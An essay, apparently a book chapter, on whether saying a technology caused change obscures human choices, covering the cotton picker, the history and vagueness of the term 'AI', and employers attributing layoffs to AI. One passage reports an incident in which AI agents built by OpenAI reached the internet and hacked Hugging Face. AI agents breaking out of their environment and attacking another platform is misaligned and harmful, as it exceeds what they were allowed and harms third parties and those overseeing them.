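Estimates vary widely on how many workers the growers replaced with machines. Economists distinguish between workers whom growers no longer needed (the "push") and workers who left for better jobs (the "pull"). In 1986 Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79 per cent of the decline in hand-picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 per cent to cheaper machine harvesting. In *The Second Great Emancipation* (2000), Holley put the split at 60 to 40, with wages again the larger share. He argues that planters in the Delta adopted the machine after the labourers had left, and used it to go on growing cotton without them.

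Grove and Heinicke think both estimates have the emphasis wrong. Their simplest evidence is that pay for picking fell by 31 per cent between 1949 and 1964, after inflation. If better jobs had been the main cause, growers would have had to compete for the remaining pickers, and pay would have risen. Growers' demand for pickers must therefore have shrunk faster than the supply.

They then modelled supply and demand in twelve states over those years. Cheaper machine harvesting accounted for half or more of the decline in most versions of the model, falling cotton prices for 3 to 21 per cent, and wages outside farming for at most 26 per cent. In the years of the Soil Bank, the amount of hand-picked cotton fell by more than one and a half times the average annual decline, even allowing for the other causes.

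The result depends on the model's assumptions. Peterson and Kislev had assumed that a heavier crop attracts more workers but does not increase growers' demand for them. When Grove and Heinicke tried the same assumption, the machine's share dropped to 10 per cent. They call the assumption questionable, with good reason, since a farmer with twice as much cotton on each acre needs more workers to harvest it.

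All these estimates concern jobs in the cotton harvest, not migration. A family that lost its work might move to Chicago the next week or spend ten years in the nearest small town. In an earlier study, Heinicke attributed at most a quarter of 1950s migration to the picker alone. *Time to Accumulate* (Yang 2024) examines how the departure of workers between 1940 and 1970 in turn changed the southern economy in later decades.

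The economists measured the cost of harvesting a pound of cotton by machine, which depended on what International Harvester and its rival John Deere charged, on publicly funded research, and on how much fertiliser growers used. Even if the machine accounts for half of the decline, that half also depended on what people decided, so the percentages do not divide responsibility between machines and people either.

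Peterson and Kislev wrote that if machines had pushed workers off the land, the research establishment and the farm machinery companies would share responsibility for the social costs of the migration. Their own finding largely cleared both. In this dispute, blaming the machine also meant blaming its makers, and the rival explanation, that workers had simply found something better, was more convenient for the firms and officials concerned. This counts against Leo Marx's assumption that naming a machine as the cause draws attention away from people, at least among readers who go on to ask who built and promoted it.

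### The shorthand objection

A sceptic might call all this pedantic, because "The White House said" is literally false of the building, yet nobody thinks the building spoke. *What Are We Talking About When We Talk About Technology*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, takes a middle position. It agrees with Leo Marx that people can refuse responsibility more easily when they attribute change to a vague idea of technology, but does not find the word altogether useless or hazardous.

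"The White House said" is harmless because any reader can tell that a press secretary spoke for the president, and reporters can question her the next day. It is harder to tell who did what in "The cotton picker drove out the sharecroppers." Planters may have bought machines and told families to leave, or the families may have left first and the planters bought machines because nobody remained to pick the crop. There are different people to question in each case, and economists have argued about these histories for decades. Someone who uses the short version does not have to choose between them and may not notice that there is a choice.

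Making technology the subject of a sentence is less likely to mislead when the text then says who was involved. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Technology Transforms Agriculture and Industry* has the kind of heading that worries Marx, but the text under it explains that federal price supports helped larger farmers buy machines that smaller ones could not afford.

They also learn that a single picker replaced fifty people and cut the cost of harvesting a bale from $40 to $5. The $5 figure looks far too low beside the estimates that Grove and Heinicke use, which include the price of the machine and the cotton it wastes. Those estimates put the cost in the Delta in 1964 at about $27 a bale by machine and $37 by hand, in 1960 prices. Planters could therefore save about $10 a bale by using the machine, but the saving was not large enough to force them to.

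Two people who had lived through the change described it differently in a 1994 documentary, *Goin' to Chicago*. "Machinery has completely taken over," said Hughley Jones of Panola County, Mississippi, using the same verb writers now use about AI. Mae Bertha Carter recalled that "they" had started using cotton pickers and that "we was told to leave the farm". She does not say who gave the order, but she makes clear that someone did. Jones probably knew just as well who owned the land around him. His sentence could work as shorthand in Panola County, but a stranger would learn very little from it.

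Some writers mean such verbs more seriously. In 2010 Kevin Kelly published *What Technology Wants*, and The New Atlantis countered the title with Marx's essay. Kelly argues that technology has tendencies of its own, though not conscious wishes, so his title can't be defended as only a manner of speaking.

### What the machine still explains

Even with every actor named, the longer version must still include the machine. Growers had wanted one for a century. Inventors tried to patent a cotton harvester as early as 1850, and Living History Farm counts more than 1,800 patents over the next hundred years. Growers therefore wanted to save labour about as much in 1900 as in 1950, so that wish cannot explain why hand-picking ended when it did. Without a working picker, planters with the same aims would have had to raise pay, bring in workers from elsewhere or grow less cotton.

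The machine spread first in California, partly because it suited the large, flat, dry fields there. A farmer in the hills of North Carolina returned his because the slopes were too steep and the terraces too narrow. Until the late 1950s, most growers also needed people with hoes to thin and weed the crop in spring, so a planter who harvested by machine could not necessarily let his workers go. Heinicke and Grove estimate that a 4 per cent fall in the cost of machine harvesting, about the yearly average, raised the machine's share of the crop by nearly two percentage points.

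The French sociologist Bruno Latour would say that this makes the picker an actor. In *Reassembling the Social* (2005), he defines an actor as anything that makes a difference to a state of affairs. He points out that we already say kettles boil water and knives cut meat. Boiling water without a kettle is a different activity. He claims only that a description would be incomplete without the kettle, not that the kettle determines what the cook does.

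Many southern planters gave their workers housing, credit and some protection in return for loyalty, and southern politicians resisted federal welfare laws that would have made workers less dependent on planters. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that this resistance ended once the cotton picker had removed planters' need for a large supply of cheap labour. If they are right, an account of American welfare policy should include the cotton picker among the policy's causes.

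In *Artifacts Have Consequences, Not Agency* (2017), the anthropologist Alf Hornborg accepts that objects have such effects but rejects Latour's use of the word "agency" for them. He argues that agency requires purposes, which machines do not have. He also considers the belief in machine agency a form of the fetishism that Karl Marx described, because people credit the machine with a power that comes from the relations of exchange behind it, including the cheap labour and raw materials that make it worth running.

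Much of this dispute is about the word "agent". The cotton picker was an agent in the way a bleaching agent is, because it caused things, but it had no goals. If its driver had steered it into an empty field, its spindles would have kept turning, and it would not have searched for cotton. Hornborg's vocabulary is more useful here because it distinguishes this kind of agency from the goal-directed agency of a planter, who could be asked why he had evicted a family.

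In *Critical Constructivism*, Feenberg raises a further difficulty with Latour's approach. Latour and his colleagues explain power as the number of effective alliances an actor forms. Feenberg thinks this fails in the most important case, the influence of capitalism on how people design technology. International Harvester, for example, built an expensive cotton picker for owners with savings or credit and high-yielding land, because it expected to sell most machines to them. A sharecropper could not have bought one, however many allies he had. The machine did have an effect, but earlier differences in wealth had shaped its design.

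### Losing control to something without a will

The political theorist Langdon Winner offers a different defence of the way people talk about technology. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), he examines the old fear that technology has escaped human control. He thinks the fear has a real basis, although he does not believe that machines have a will of their own. Large technical systems work only under certain conditions, so people rearrange their surroundings to provide those conditions. In time, people may also adjust their goals to suit the means they have, which Winner calls reverse adaptation.

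In *The Whale and the Reactor* (1986), Winner writes that useful instruments are also "enduring frameworks of social and political action". One of his examples, a mechanical tomato harvester developed by University of California researchers, closely resembles the cotton picker. It cost more than $50,000 and paid off only on large farms. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the harvest increased. By the late 1970s the industry had lost an estimated 32,000 jobs. In Winner's account, the researchers, manufacturers and large growers each did what they were used to doing, without any plot, and the results repeatedly favoured the same people.

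Cotton growers were under similar pressure. When western farmers mechanised, they produced more cotton at lower cost, which helped to push down the price for everyone else. A grower in Georgia who refused to buy a picker still had to sell at the lower price. International Harvester did not foresee the demand for pickers. In 1947 it estimated the entire potential market at 7,113 machines, but by 1963 it had sold more than 24,000. Someone living through this might reasonably say that nobody was in control.

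But some people had more control than others. Congress chose to pay for research on mechanisation, and it could have paid to retrain the workers who lost their jobs. Campaigners asked for retraining or help with moving and did not get it, although the government has since helped workers who lose their jobs to foreign trade. The change may have seemed beyond anyone's control to the Georgia grower, but in Washington it looked like the result of a series of votes on farm policy.

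This also weakens Leo Marx's claim that the wording makes citizens feel powerless. Black farm workers in Mississippi in 1955 *were* politically powerless, because state and local officials kept nearly all of them from voting. A more accurate sentence about the mechanical cotton picker would not have changed that. It could have done more for voters elsewhere, whose representatives were funding the research and the Soil Bank.

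## How "AI" came to name one thing

"Technology" acquired its modern meaning over several decades without anyone deciding on it, whereas "artificial intelligence" has a known author and date. Four researchers used the term in an application dated 31 August 1955, which asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for a summer of research at Dartmouth College.

In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but they did not define intelligence. They listed seven problems: writing programs that use a computer's full capacity, getting computers to use language, arranging artificial nerve cells so that they form concepts, measuring how much work a calculation needs, building machines that improve themselves,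 forming abstractions from sensory data, and using randomness to produce creativity. Some of these could be studied separately; a mathematician could spend a career measuring the length of calculations without studying nerve cells.

John McCarthy, then a young mathematician at Dartmouth, chose the name "artificial intelligence". He recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987) that he and Claude Shannon had been collecting papers for a book, which they called *Automata Studies* because Shannon wanted a modest title that did not suggest machine intelligence. McCarthy found many of the papers pedestrian, so for the summer project he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast".

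The foundation gave $7,500, half of what the applicants had asked for. Most of the guests stayed briefly, and the group did no real joint work and wrote no report. McCarthy still thought the project had mattered, partly because it named the subject. When he and Marvin Minsky proposed an artificial intelligence laboratory to Jerome Wiesner of MIT in 1958, Wiesner was enthusiastic rather than puzzled. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had arrived at Dartmouth with a working program, kept calling their research "complex information processing" for some years.

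The linguist Emily Bender considers the phrase a marketing term from its first use. Bender (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the applicants needed a name that would cover diverse problems, appeal to a funder and set them apart from cybernetics, the neighbouring field led by Norbert Wiener. McCarthy's recollections support much of this, but he also meant the name literally. He thought a field should state its long-term goal, and his was to build intelligent machines.

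Unlike "technology", which named a branch of study before it named any machines, McCarthy's phrase first named something yet to be built. It soon came to name the research field as well, and eventually products. Someone who says "AI" today may therefore mean the original goal, the field or a particular product.

### A new label for data analysis

The phrase first became popular in the press in the 1980s and then fell out of fashion. Katz (2017), in *Manufacturing an Artificial Intelligence Revolution*, argues that large technology companies revived it in the 2010s as a new label for much the same work they had been selling for years as "big data", the statistical analysis of very large collections of records.

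Katz counted how often the two terms occurred in academic journals and the media between 1980 and 2016. "Artificial intelligence" surged in the late 2000s and rose most sharply in 2013, after "big data" had become popular. He also found that the share of papers mentioning artificial intelligence at NIPS, a conference mainly on machine learning, roughly doubled between 2005 and 2015. Meanwhile, Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon and Uber hired academics to run new AI laboratories. Katz lists eleven of them, all of whom had published at NIPS, including Geoffrey Hinton, who went to Google from Toronto, and Yann LeCun, who went to Facebook from New York University. The companies were much less interested in older branches of the field, such as representing knowledge in logical form.

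The surge of interest in 2013 may also have come simply from the methods starting to work. In 2012 a neural network from Hinton's group won a large image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Katz considers this explanation and finds it insufficient. But researchers at NIPS were already using the phrase more often in the 2000s, before Hinton and LeCun took their company posts in 2013, so the companies probably amplified a change that academics had begun. Katz's low estimate of the systems has not held up either, though his evidence that the label moved from one set of methods to another does not depend on it.

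The people who promoted "AI" are easier to identify than those who promoted "technology". Tympas could say which employers gained when "technology" spread, but not that any of them had chosen the word. Katz can name the companies and laboratories that promoted "AI", and the people they hired. "AI" also spread faster. About a century passed between Jacob Bigelow's *Elements of Technology* and the earliest date that historians give for "technology" in everyday speech, whereas "AI" went from an unfashionable research term to a standard one in company presentations within a few years.

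The two words also group things differently. A locomotive, its track and the company's timetable are parts of one railroad, and none is much use without the others. Bender's list of what people call AI includes programs that predict the shape of proteins, play chess, transcribe speech, recommend films, match photographs of faces and generate text. The chess program doesn't need any of the others to run. Bender concludes that the common name makes separate systems, built for separate purposes, look like one flexible learner. This was a fair description of the field for most of its history, but it is less true now, because a single large language model can translate, write programs, describe a photograph and answer questions about chemistry, all with the same weights.

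People also use "AI" for everything that keeps such a model running, so the word groups similar systems together and also groups the parts within each system.

In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence", or SI, saying the new term better captures the promise of these technologies. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that the order covers exactly what an existing statute calls artificial intelligence. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. California's governor told state agencies to keep the old term. Federal web pages now use both terms, and six of the twelve research projects in one Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence"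 still have "AI" in their names.

The order renamed every AI program "SI" but left the programs themselves unchanged, so the new name can only have changed how people regard them. The statute defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This wording is more careful than that of most headlines because it specifies that people set the objectives.

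### Arguing about "it"

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman thinks the controversy about AI has made people more confident that it is a single thing. In *The uncontroversial 'thingness' of AI* (2023), she asks how people came to accept without dispute that AI is a thing, even though "it" provokes so many disputes.

Suppose one economist predicts that AI will destroy office work and another predicts that it will create better jobs. Both assume that there is something called AI that will have an effect. A minister who listens to them concludes that AI is important and funds an AI institute. The institute hires AI researchers and publishes AI forecasts, and this makes the category look more solid. Suchman calls this a "hardening of the categories", a phrase she borrows from the philosopher Helen Verran. She warns that critics who attack AI without questioning the category may help reproduce both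 the category and the impression that AI acts.

Suchman does not deny that the techniques exist, or that they are multiplying and use a great deal of data and computing power. She wants people to ask where particular techniques are in use, whose interests are involved and what the effects are. She could accept that an insurer's software now assesses the claims that six clerks used to handle, but she objects to generalizing from that software to "AI".

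In passages quoted by Stephen Downes on his website, Suchman says that the thingness of AI works through a "strategic vagueness" that serves its promoters. But she also writes that "AI" can be read as a label for the currently dominant techniques that extract statistical correlations from large datasets by adjusting parameters in response to feedback. This definition comes close to describing a trained system, and an inspector could use it to classify most software as AI or not without much trouble. The vagueness therefore comes from how promoters use the word, and a speaker who wants to be clear can avoid it.

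People can argue about AI, as they do about agriculture, without assuming it is a single thing with a will. Suchman's argument is strongest when the general term affects a decision, such as when a minister funds "AI" without asking which techniques the money will support.

### Three ways to be unclear

The computer scientist Sasha Luccioni and the philosopher Travis LaCroix extend the criticism to protesters in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026). They distinguish three ways in which the term "AI" is indeterminate.

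*Referential indeterminacy* means that speakers use "AI" for different kinds of things and move between them without saying so. Vandals at Mila, an AI research institute in Montréal, left graffiti calling on people to burn data centres. Placards at protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and figures for the water that chatbots use. Companies benefit from the same shifts. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said in 2026 that fossil fuel use would rise for some years, but that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". His argument uses the benefits of one kind of software to justify the electricity used by another. Luccioni and LaCroix object that the programs most useful for climate modelling or materials research are mostly small and predictive, while large language models are driving the construction of data centres.

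*Conceptual indeterminacy* means that people do not agree on what makes something AI. South Korea and Kazakhstan define it in law by its ability to imitate human thinking. The European Union and the United States put more weight on autonomy and on producing predictions or decisions. A program that adjusts a factory's heating from past temperature readings makes decisions but hardly imitates human thinking, so it could count as AI in the European Union but not in South Korea.

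*Ontological indeterminacy* is about whether the things that pass the test have anything deeper in common. Hospitals could look for breast cancer with a very large neural network or with a small program that combines many simple decision rules. Both would count as AI under most definitions, but they work differently, and the neural network uses far more energy.

Luccioni and LaCroix say that none of the three implies the others. Jade, similarly, had an agreed definition but was not a single kind of thing. Jewellers knew what they meant by the word and agreed fairly well on which stones qualified, but in the nineteenth century a chemist showed that those stones were two different minerals.

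The ontological point applies less to what most people now mean by "AI". Luccioni and LaCroix note that the public and the financial markets largely equate "AI" with large language models and chatbots. These systems have a lot in common, including their basic design and how developers train them. When "AI" refers to the whole research field, it may be like "jade", which names two different minerals. In a conversation about ChatGPT, it may be more like "diesel engine", which names one kind of machine.

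They also observe that calling a product "AI" suggests that it is sophisticated and perhaps intelligent or independent, so the term is not a neutral description. The White House gave nearly the same reason for preferring "Super Intelligence".

### Does protest help the companies?

Luccioni and LaCroix then argue that the unclear word "AI" has political effects. They draw on the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of moral panics, in which the press typically exaggerates a minor incident, politicians and other authorities condemn a group of outsiders, experts propose remedies, and the resulting controls outlast the fear. They think the alarm about AI reverses part of this pattern, because the heads of the companies that make AI are spreading it. Executives who warn that their product could destroy civilisation are also telling investors that it is powerful. Their warnings may also justify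 licensing rules that only large companies can afford to follow. When protesters attack "AI" as a single, increasingly independent force, they reinforce this image of its power and overlook the firms that built the systems.

*Creating certainty where there is none* (Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat, 2025) calls AI a "mobilising political concept" and finds four themes in what influential figures say about it. These figures equate human and artificial intelligence and suggest that AI affects everyone equally. They ascribe agency to AI and obscure the people who develop it. Their economic assumptions favour particular interests. They also present the future as certain, which leaves little room for democratic decisions beyond how to prepare for it.

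The US government's website *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan* shows how the mass noun helps to mobilise people. It says that the United States is in a race for dominance in super intelligence, and that whoever has the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards. Without a single noun, it would be hard to rally a country to race in protein prediction, face matching and film recommendations all at once.

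Garibay-Petersen and colleagues studied influential speakers, so their findings concern what those people say, not what audiences come to believe. Luccioni and LaCroix need more evidence than this for their claim that protest strengthens the companies. They cite many alarming headlines but do not compare any company's standing before and after a protest. Some of their own examples suggest the opposite. San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted data centre construction in response to public opposition, which was almost certainly unwelcome to the companies that wanted to build there. Even if the protesters wrote "AI" on their placards, officials were able to identify data centre construction as the specific activity to stop.

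They also define the source of the alarm too narrowly. They attribute it mainly to company executives, chief scientists and investors, but they mention in their introduction warnings from some of the field's most respected researchers and open letters with thousands of signatures.

They also write that if "AI" is not a unified class of technologies, policy to govern it must fail. But legislators regulate "vehicles" and "medicines" by defining them in law and leaving the boundary cases to regulators and courts. Luccioni and LaCroix report that the EU's AI Act has required companies to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and that OpenAI and Anthropic have introduced marking as a result. A law with a broad definition has therefore had at least some effect.

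### Vague words and real dangers

What Luccioni and LaCroix show about the word "AI" does not establish that the dangers people attribute to AI are imaginary. They come close to that conclusion when they call existential risk "inflated" and describe the object of the panic as a fictional projection of commercial software. "Chemicals" is at least as vague as "AI", and people who say that chemicals are poisoning them are often wrong, but lead in drinking water did poison children, whatever their parents called it.

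Whether somebody profits from a warning also has no bearing on whether it is true. A company that sells locks benefits when people fear burglary, but its customers can look up the number of burglaries. Readers should heavily discount a chief executive's statement if it is the only evidence for a danger, but not if outsiders with nothing to gain have found the same thing. Companies also profit from reassuring customers, so the same caution applies when they say that a product is safe.

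To show that a described danger is unreal, a critic has to examine the description, starting by replacing "AI" with a particular system, or a recognisable kind of system, and stating what access it has, what it would do and who would be harmed. Sometimes the claim fails at this point because no single system has all the properties that the warning combined. Otherwise, the critic has to check the facts. Testers may find that the system cannot do what the warning describes, or does it only when instructed. An ordinary safeguard may reliably stop it. Or the harm may depend on a hospital or bank giving software more control than any of them would.

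An argument about a system that does not exist yet has to rest on trends and on what similar systems do, because nobody can test the system itself. A critic can say which step of that argument is weak, but saying "the word is vague" does not challenge any step.

In July 2026, AI agents developed by OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Luccioni and LaCroix complain that talk of "rogue" agents presented OpenAI's security failures as quirks of the software. They are right that an account of the incident should mention the company. But "software that OpenAI had built broke into another company's platform" does so, and is no less worrying than saying that a rogue AI did it.

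They also argue that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms such as pollution and the strain on electricity supplies. This could be true even if catastrophe were likely. Their evidence is mixed here too, since they describe data centres as a major issue in the 2026 midterm elections, when warnings of catastrophe were in the headlines almost constantly.

### Other words

Some critics want to change the vocabulary. Inie, Zukerman and Bender published *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"* in the journal *First Monday* in February 2026. Its subtitle describes a move from "wishful mnemonics" to accurate names. A wishful mnemonic is a label that describes what a programmer hopes a program does, such as "understand" as the name of a routine. In a companion essay, *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Inie object to saying that a chatbot answers questions, makes mistakes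 or makes up facts. They speak of "probabilistic automation systems" instead. Glessmer (2026), an academic who discusses the *First Monday* paper on her blog, has decided to say "AI products" instead of "AI tools", as a reminder that companies sell them for profit.

These proposals deal with different parts of the problem. Removing "answers" and "understands" reduces personification, but "probabilistic automation is taking over functions that people used to perform" still leaves out the managers, as the original did. SALAMI ("Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences"), a satirical alternative that Luccioni and LaCroix mention, has the same flaw. The name makes a takeover sound absurd but doesn't identify who bought the system. Glessmer's small change does more to point to the people involved, because it refers to a product, which someone sells.

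The Center on Privacy and Technology at Georgetown University's law school went further in March 2022. It announced that it would stop using the terms "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" in its own work. Emily Tucker, its director, explained the decision in *Artifice and Intelligence* and gave the staff four rules:

- say as specifically as possible what a technology is and how it works
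- say where secrecy on the part of a company or government prevents them from understanding it
- name the companies responsible for making and spreading it
- attribute agency to the people who build and use it, never to the technology itself

These rules almost turn the rewriting test into a house style. A writer who follows them cannot report that "AI is rejecting patients' claims". She has to find out which insurer uses which company's software and, if neither will explain how it works, say so. Her article will take longer to write, but it will be much more useful to a patient who wants to appeal.

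The ban on attributing agency to technology is harder to defend than the rest of the style guide. It seems right for a camera that matches faces, but whether some trained systems are agents is a factual question that a style guide cannot settle in advance.

Giving up the general word altogether also causes problems. If a law regulates ChatGPT by name, OpenAI can escape it by renaming the product. A law could instead use a technical threshold, as President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order did when it required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Luccioni and LaCroix say that the order was out of date almost as soon as it took effect. Legislators choose vague terms partly because precise ones become obsolete faster.

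Some claims also concern many systems at once. If a thousand employers each hand a few tasks to software from different vendors, a reader can check every case, with each employer and product named, and still not see how much work has moved in total. Describing the total requires a noun that covers all the software, just as a city planner needs the word "traffic" as well as the names of the drivers. Most warnings about a gradual loss of control are claims of this sort. "Trained systems" would work in many of them and is easier to define than "AI", though few newspaper readers would recognise the term.

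Luccioni and LaCroix recommend naming the exact tools when a study measures productivity or energy use, but they do not propose abolishing the word "AI". They also want more "AI literacy" among the public. They write that, because AI is relatively new, "it is still possible to shift its path", which treats AI as one thing even though they argue at length that it is not.

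## Firms that name AI as the cause: layoffs and lawsuits

An employer that lays off staff may say that AI has made their jobs unnecessary, and a company facing a lawsuit may say that its software caused the harm by itself. Both make AI the subject of the sentence, and unlike a headline writer, they have a motive to do so because they have something to explain. If talk of AI hides the people who make decisions, it should do so in these cases.

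### Two counts of layoffs

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, publishes a monthly count of the job cuts that US employers announce. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, gives the total for January to November 2026 as 692,510. Employers attributed 142,393 of these cuts, or 21 per cent, to AI, according to Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*. In the same months of 2025, they attributed 54,694 cuts to AI, less than 5 per cent of a much larger total.

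New York State's Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give 90 days' notice of a mass layoff. In March 2025, the state's Department of Labor added a checkbox to the form for employers to indicate whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses. Employers that tick it must name the technology. According to GovTech's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers by early 2026, and none of the notices listed AI.

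| | Challenger's count | New York's notices |
|---|---|---|
| Area | United States | New York State |
| Period | January to November 2026 | March 2025 to early 2026 |
| Material | employers' announcements, including long-term plans | notices of layoffs above a certain size |
| What counts | the employer gave AI as a reason | the employer ticked the box |
| Result | 142,393 of 692,510 job cuts | none of nearly 28,300 workers |

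National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) still reported in May that none of more than 160 companies had ticked the box. Giella repeated this on 3 December 2026, but she was describing "the year since" the change, so her statement may not cover notices employers filed after the spring.

The two results can both be correct, although they look contradictory. Most of New York's first year fell in 2025, when employers nationally blamed AI for under 5 per cent of cuts. At that rate, New York employers would have attributed about 1,300 dismissals to AI in their notices, rather than the roughly 5,900 implied by a 21 per cent share. Three or four large companies could account for 1,300 dismissals, and it would not be very strange if none of them had laid off many people in New York.

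Many layoffs also never reach the state's records because they fall below the reporting thresholds. According to *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025), an employer has to report a mass layoff if it dismisses 250 full-time employees within 30 days, or 25 if they make up at least a third of the staff at the site. A company with 1,000 people in a Manhattan office can therefore dismiss 200 of them without filing a notice. Companies may also announce cuts years before they dismiss anyone. Procter & Gamble said in November 2026 that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 per cent by 2030.

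The 162 employers dismissed nearly 28,300 people, and none acknowledged to New York that new technology had played a part. The breadth of the state's question makes this harder to believe. "Technological innovation or automation" includes warehouse robots and supermarket self-checkouts as well as chatbots, and the technology need only have contributed to the layoffs.

The National Law Review article says that AI may not yet be causing mass layoffs in New York, but it also lists reasons why an employer might leave the box empty. The legislature never amended the statute to match the form, so employers may think the question is optional, although Gutstein and Uddin call the checkbox mandatory. The state has not defined "technological innovation or automation". Employers may also think the question is about the sole reason for a layoff. The zero is therefore better evidence of how employers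 fill in the form than of why jobs were cut.

Challenger's number has a different weakness, which Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out. It reflects the reasons employers give and does not independently measure what caused each cut, so an employer who blames AI for 500 cuts adds 500 to the total even if no software can do the work. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-market data firm Lightcast, told the magazine that she did not see AI replacing workers on a large scale in the labour data.

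### Telling investors and telling a state

United Parcel Service (UPS) gave two accounts of the same layoffs in early 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that UPS's chief executive, Carol Tomé, had linked the largest layoffs in the company's history partly to new technologies, including AI. She said machine learning allowed salespeople to put together proposals without asking pricing experts. A UPS spokesperson later said that AI was not replacing workers and that executives had made no explicit connection between AI and the layoffs. Fortune called this kind of messaging a two-step, in which companies want investors to see that AI helps them do more with less but do not want the public to connect it with lost jobs.

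A company that tells investors it needs fewer people because of AI presents the layoffs as a gain in efficiency. If it blamed falling sales or admitted that it had hired too many people, the same layoffs would look like a failure. The employer gains nothing by telling a state labour department the same thing. If it ticks the box on the department's form, it has to answer a further question and may attract the attention of unions, reporters and legislators. Before the form changed, Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' possible reluctance as an obstacle.

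Given these incentives, New York's figure is probably too low. Challenger's may be too high, but this is less certain, because some employers who replace people with software may prefer to keep quiet in public too, as the UPS spokesperson did. Challenger then counts their cuts under some other reason.

Leo Marx's charge of concealment only partly fits these records. If an insurer announces that it is cutting 500 jobs because of AI, a dismissed clerk knows whom to blame, but she cannot tell whether the insurer had a choice. Its managers might instead have retrained her, shortened everyone's hours or let the staff shrink as people retired. By naming AI as the cause, they make the layoff sound like the consequence of an invention, and she may not think to ask about the alternatives.

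Leaving out AI does not reveal these choices. Employers who filed notices in New York gave reasons such as economic circumstances, the end of a contract, bankruptcy, a sale or a relocation. "Economic circumstances" is at least as abstract as "AI" and, unlike AI, is not a product that a vendor sells. If some of these employers had given the work to software, their notices hid the software's role, whereas historians of technology fear that naming a technology hides people's choices.

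### Rewriting "AI cut the jobs"

The rewriting test, which replaces the abstract subject with the people who could have decided otherwise, works fairly well on Tomé's explanation. UPS's salespeople had begun to prepare proposals using machine learning, so they no longer needed to consult the pricing experts. UPS's executives took this into account when they decided how many jobs to cut.

This version shows that Tomé and the spokesperson might both have been right, because software can make a layoff possible without being the reason for it. The executives may have wanted to save money because of conditions in the parcel business, and cut some jobs they could not have cut before. Or they may not have considered cuts until they saw what the software could do. The rewritten account also prompts readers to ask questions that "AI cut the jobs" does not, such as how many of the people who left were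 pricing experts.

An employer could use the same four words in several quite different situations. Suppose that a bank dismisses 300 people who answer customers' calls:

- Its software has handled most of the calls for six months. The managers wanted to save on wages all along, and the software explains why they could do so now.
- The managers expect software to handle the calls next year. Their forecast explains the layoff, and they may have to hire people again if it proves wrong.
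- The bank needs money to pay for AI projects elsewhere in the business. The cost of the software explains the layoff, and somebody still has to answer the phones.
- Profits have fallen and the managers would have dismissed the same people anyway. AI explains only the wording of the announcement.

If the bank cites AI, Challenger's count includes all 300 cuts in each case. Human Resources Director suggests a useful way to tell these cases apart. If a firm cannot name the work its AI plan redesigns, the plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting. In the first case the bank can name the calls, the software and the date the software took over the calls, but in the last it has no such details to give.

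Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, told Giella that consumer goods makers and insurers had joined technology companies in citing AI, and were tying it to long-term plans for how they get work done. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November 2026, their highest monthly total on record. Long-term plans make the forecasting case more common, and nobody can check a forecast on the day of the announcement.

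### What legislators want employers to disclose

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 951 on 30 September 2026. According to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026), employers must make additional disclosures when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, a relocation or a termination. The size of layoff that requires notice, the 60-day notice period and the penalties stay the same. The bill takes effect in July 2027. A state department will then publish quarterly summaries of these technological displacements and study AI's effect on hiring.

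California has put the duty in the statute itself, which removes one of the excuses available in New York. But employers must still judge whether AI caused a layoff, and they have the same reasons as employers in New York to decide that it did not. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that without clear guidance on what counts in New York, "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox". Californian employers will need such guidance too.

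In June 2026, New York's legislature sought better information by passing the AI Labor Information Act, which would require publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects their workforce. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026), a press release from late August, lists what they would have to count, including employees displaced because of AI, hours reduced, jobs created, and positions eliminated "because businesses chose not to refill them due to AI". Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by then.

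The wording about unfilled positions is unusually exact, because businesses make the choice in it and AI is their reason. It also covers job losses that layoff notices miss, since a company doesn't have to file a notice when it stops replacing people who retire.

State Senator George Borrello voted against the bill. The Post-Journal's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* (2026) reports that he objected to fining companies $500 a day for failing to report, and asked how anyone would know that AI had had an effect. He was not sure whether it would count if he used ChatGPT to write an advertisement instead of hiring somebody.

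The question is reasonable, and economists who study cotton farming have argued over a version of it for decades. The claim that AI displaced a worker implies that the employer would otherwise have kept or hired one, and employers often do not know whether they would have. But they face the same difficulty when they attribute a layoff to economic circumstances, so it is hardly a reason to stop asking only about AI.

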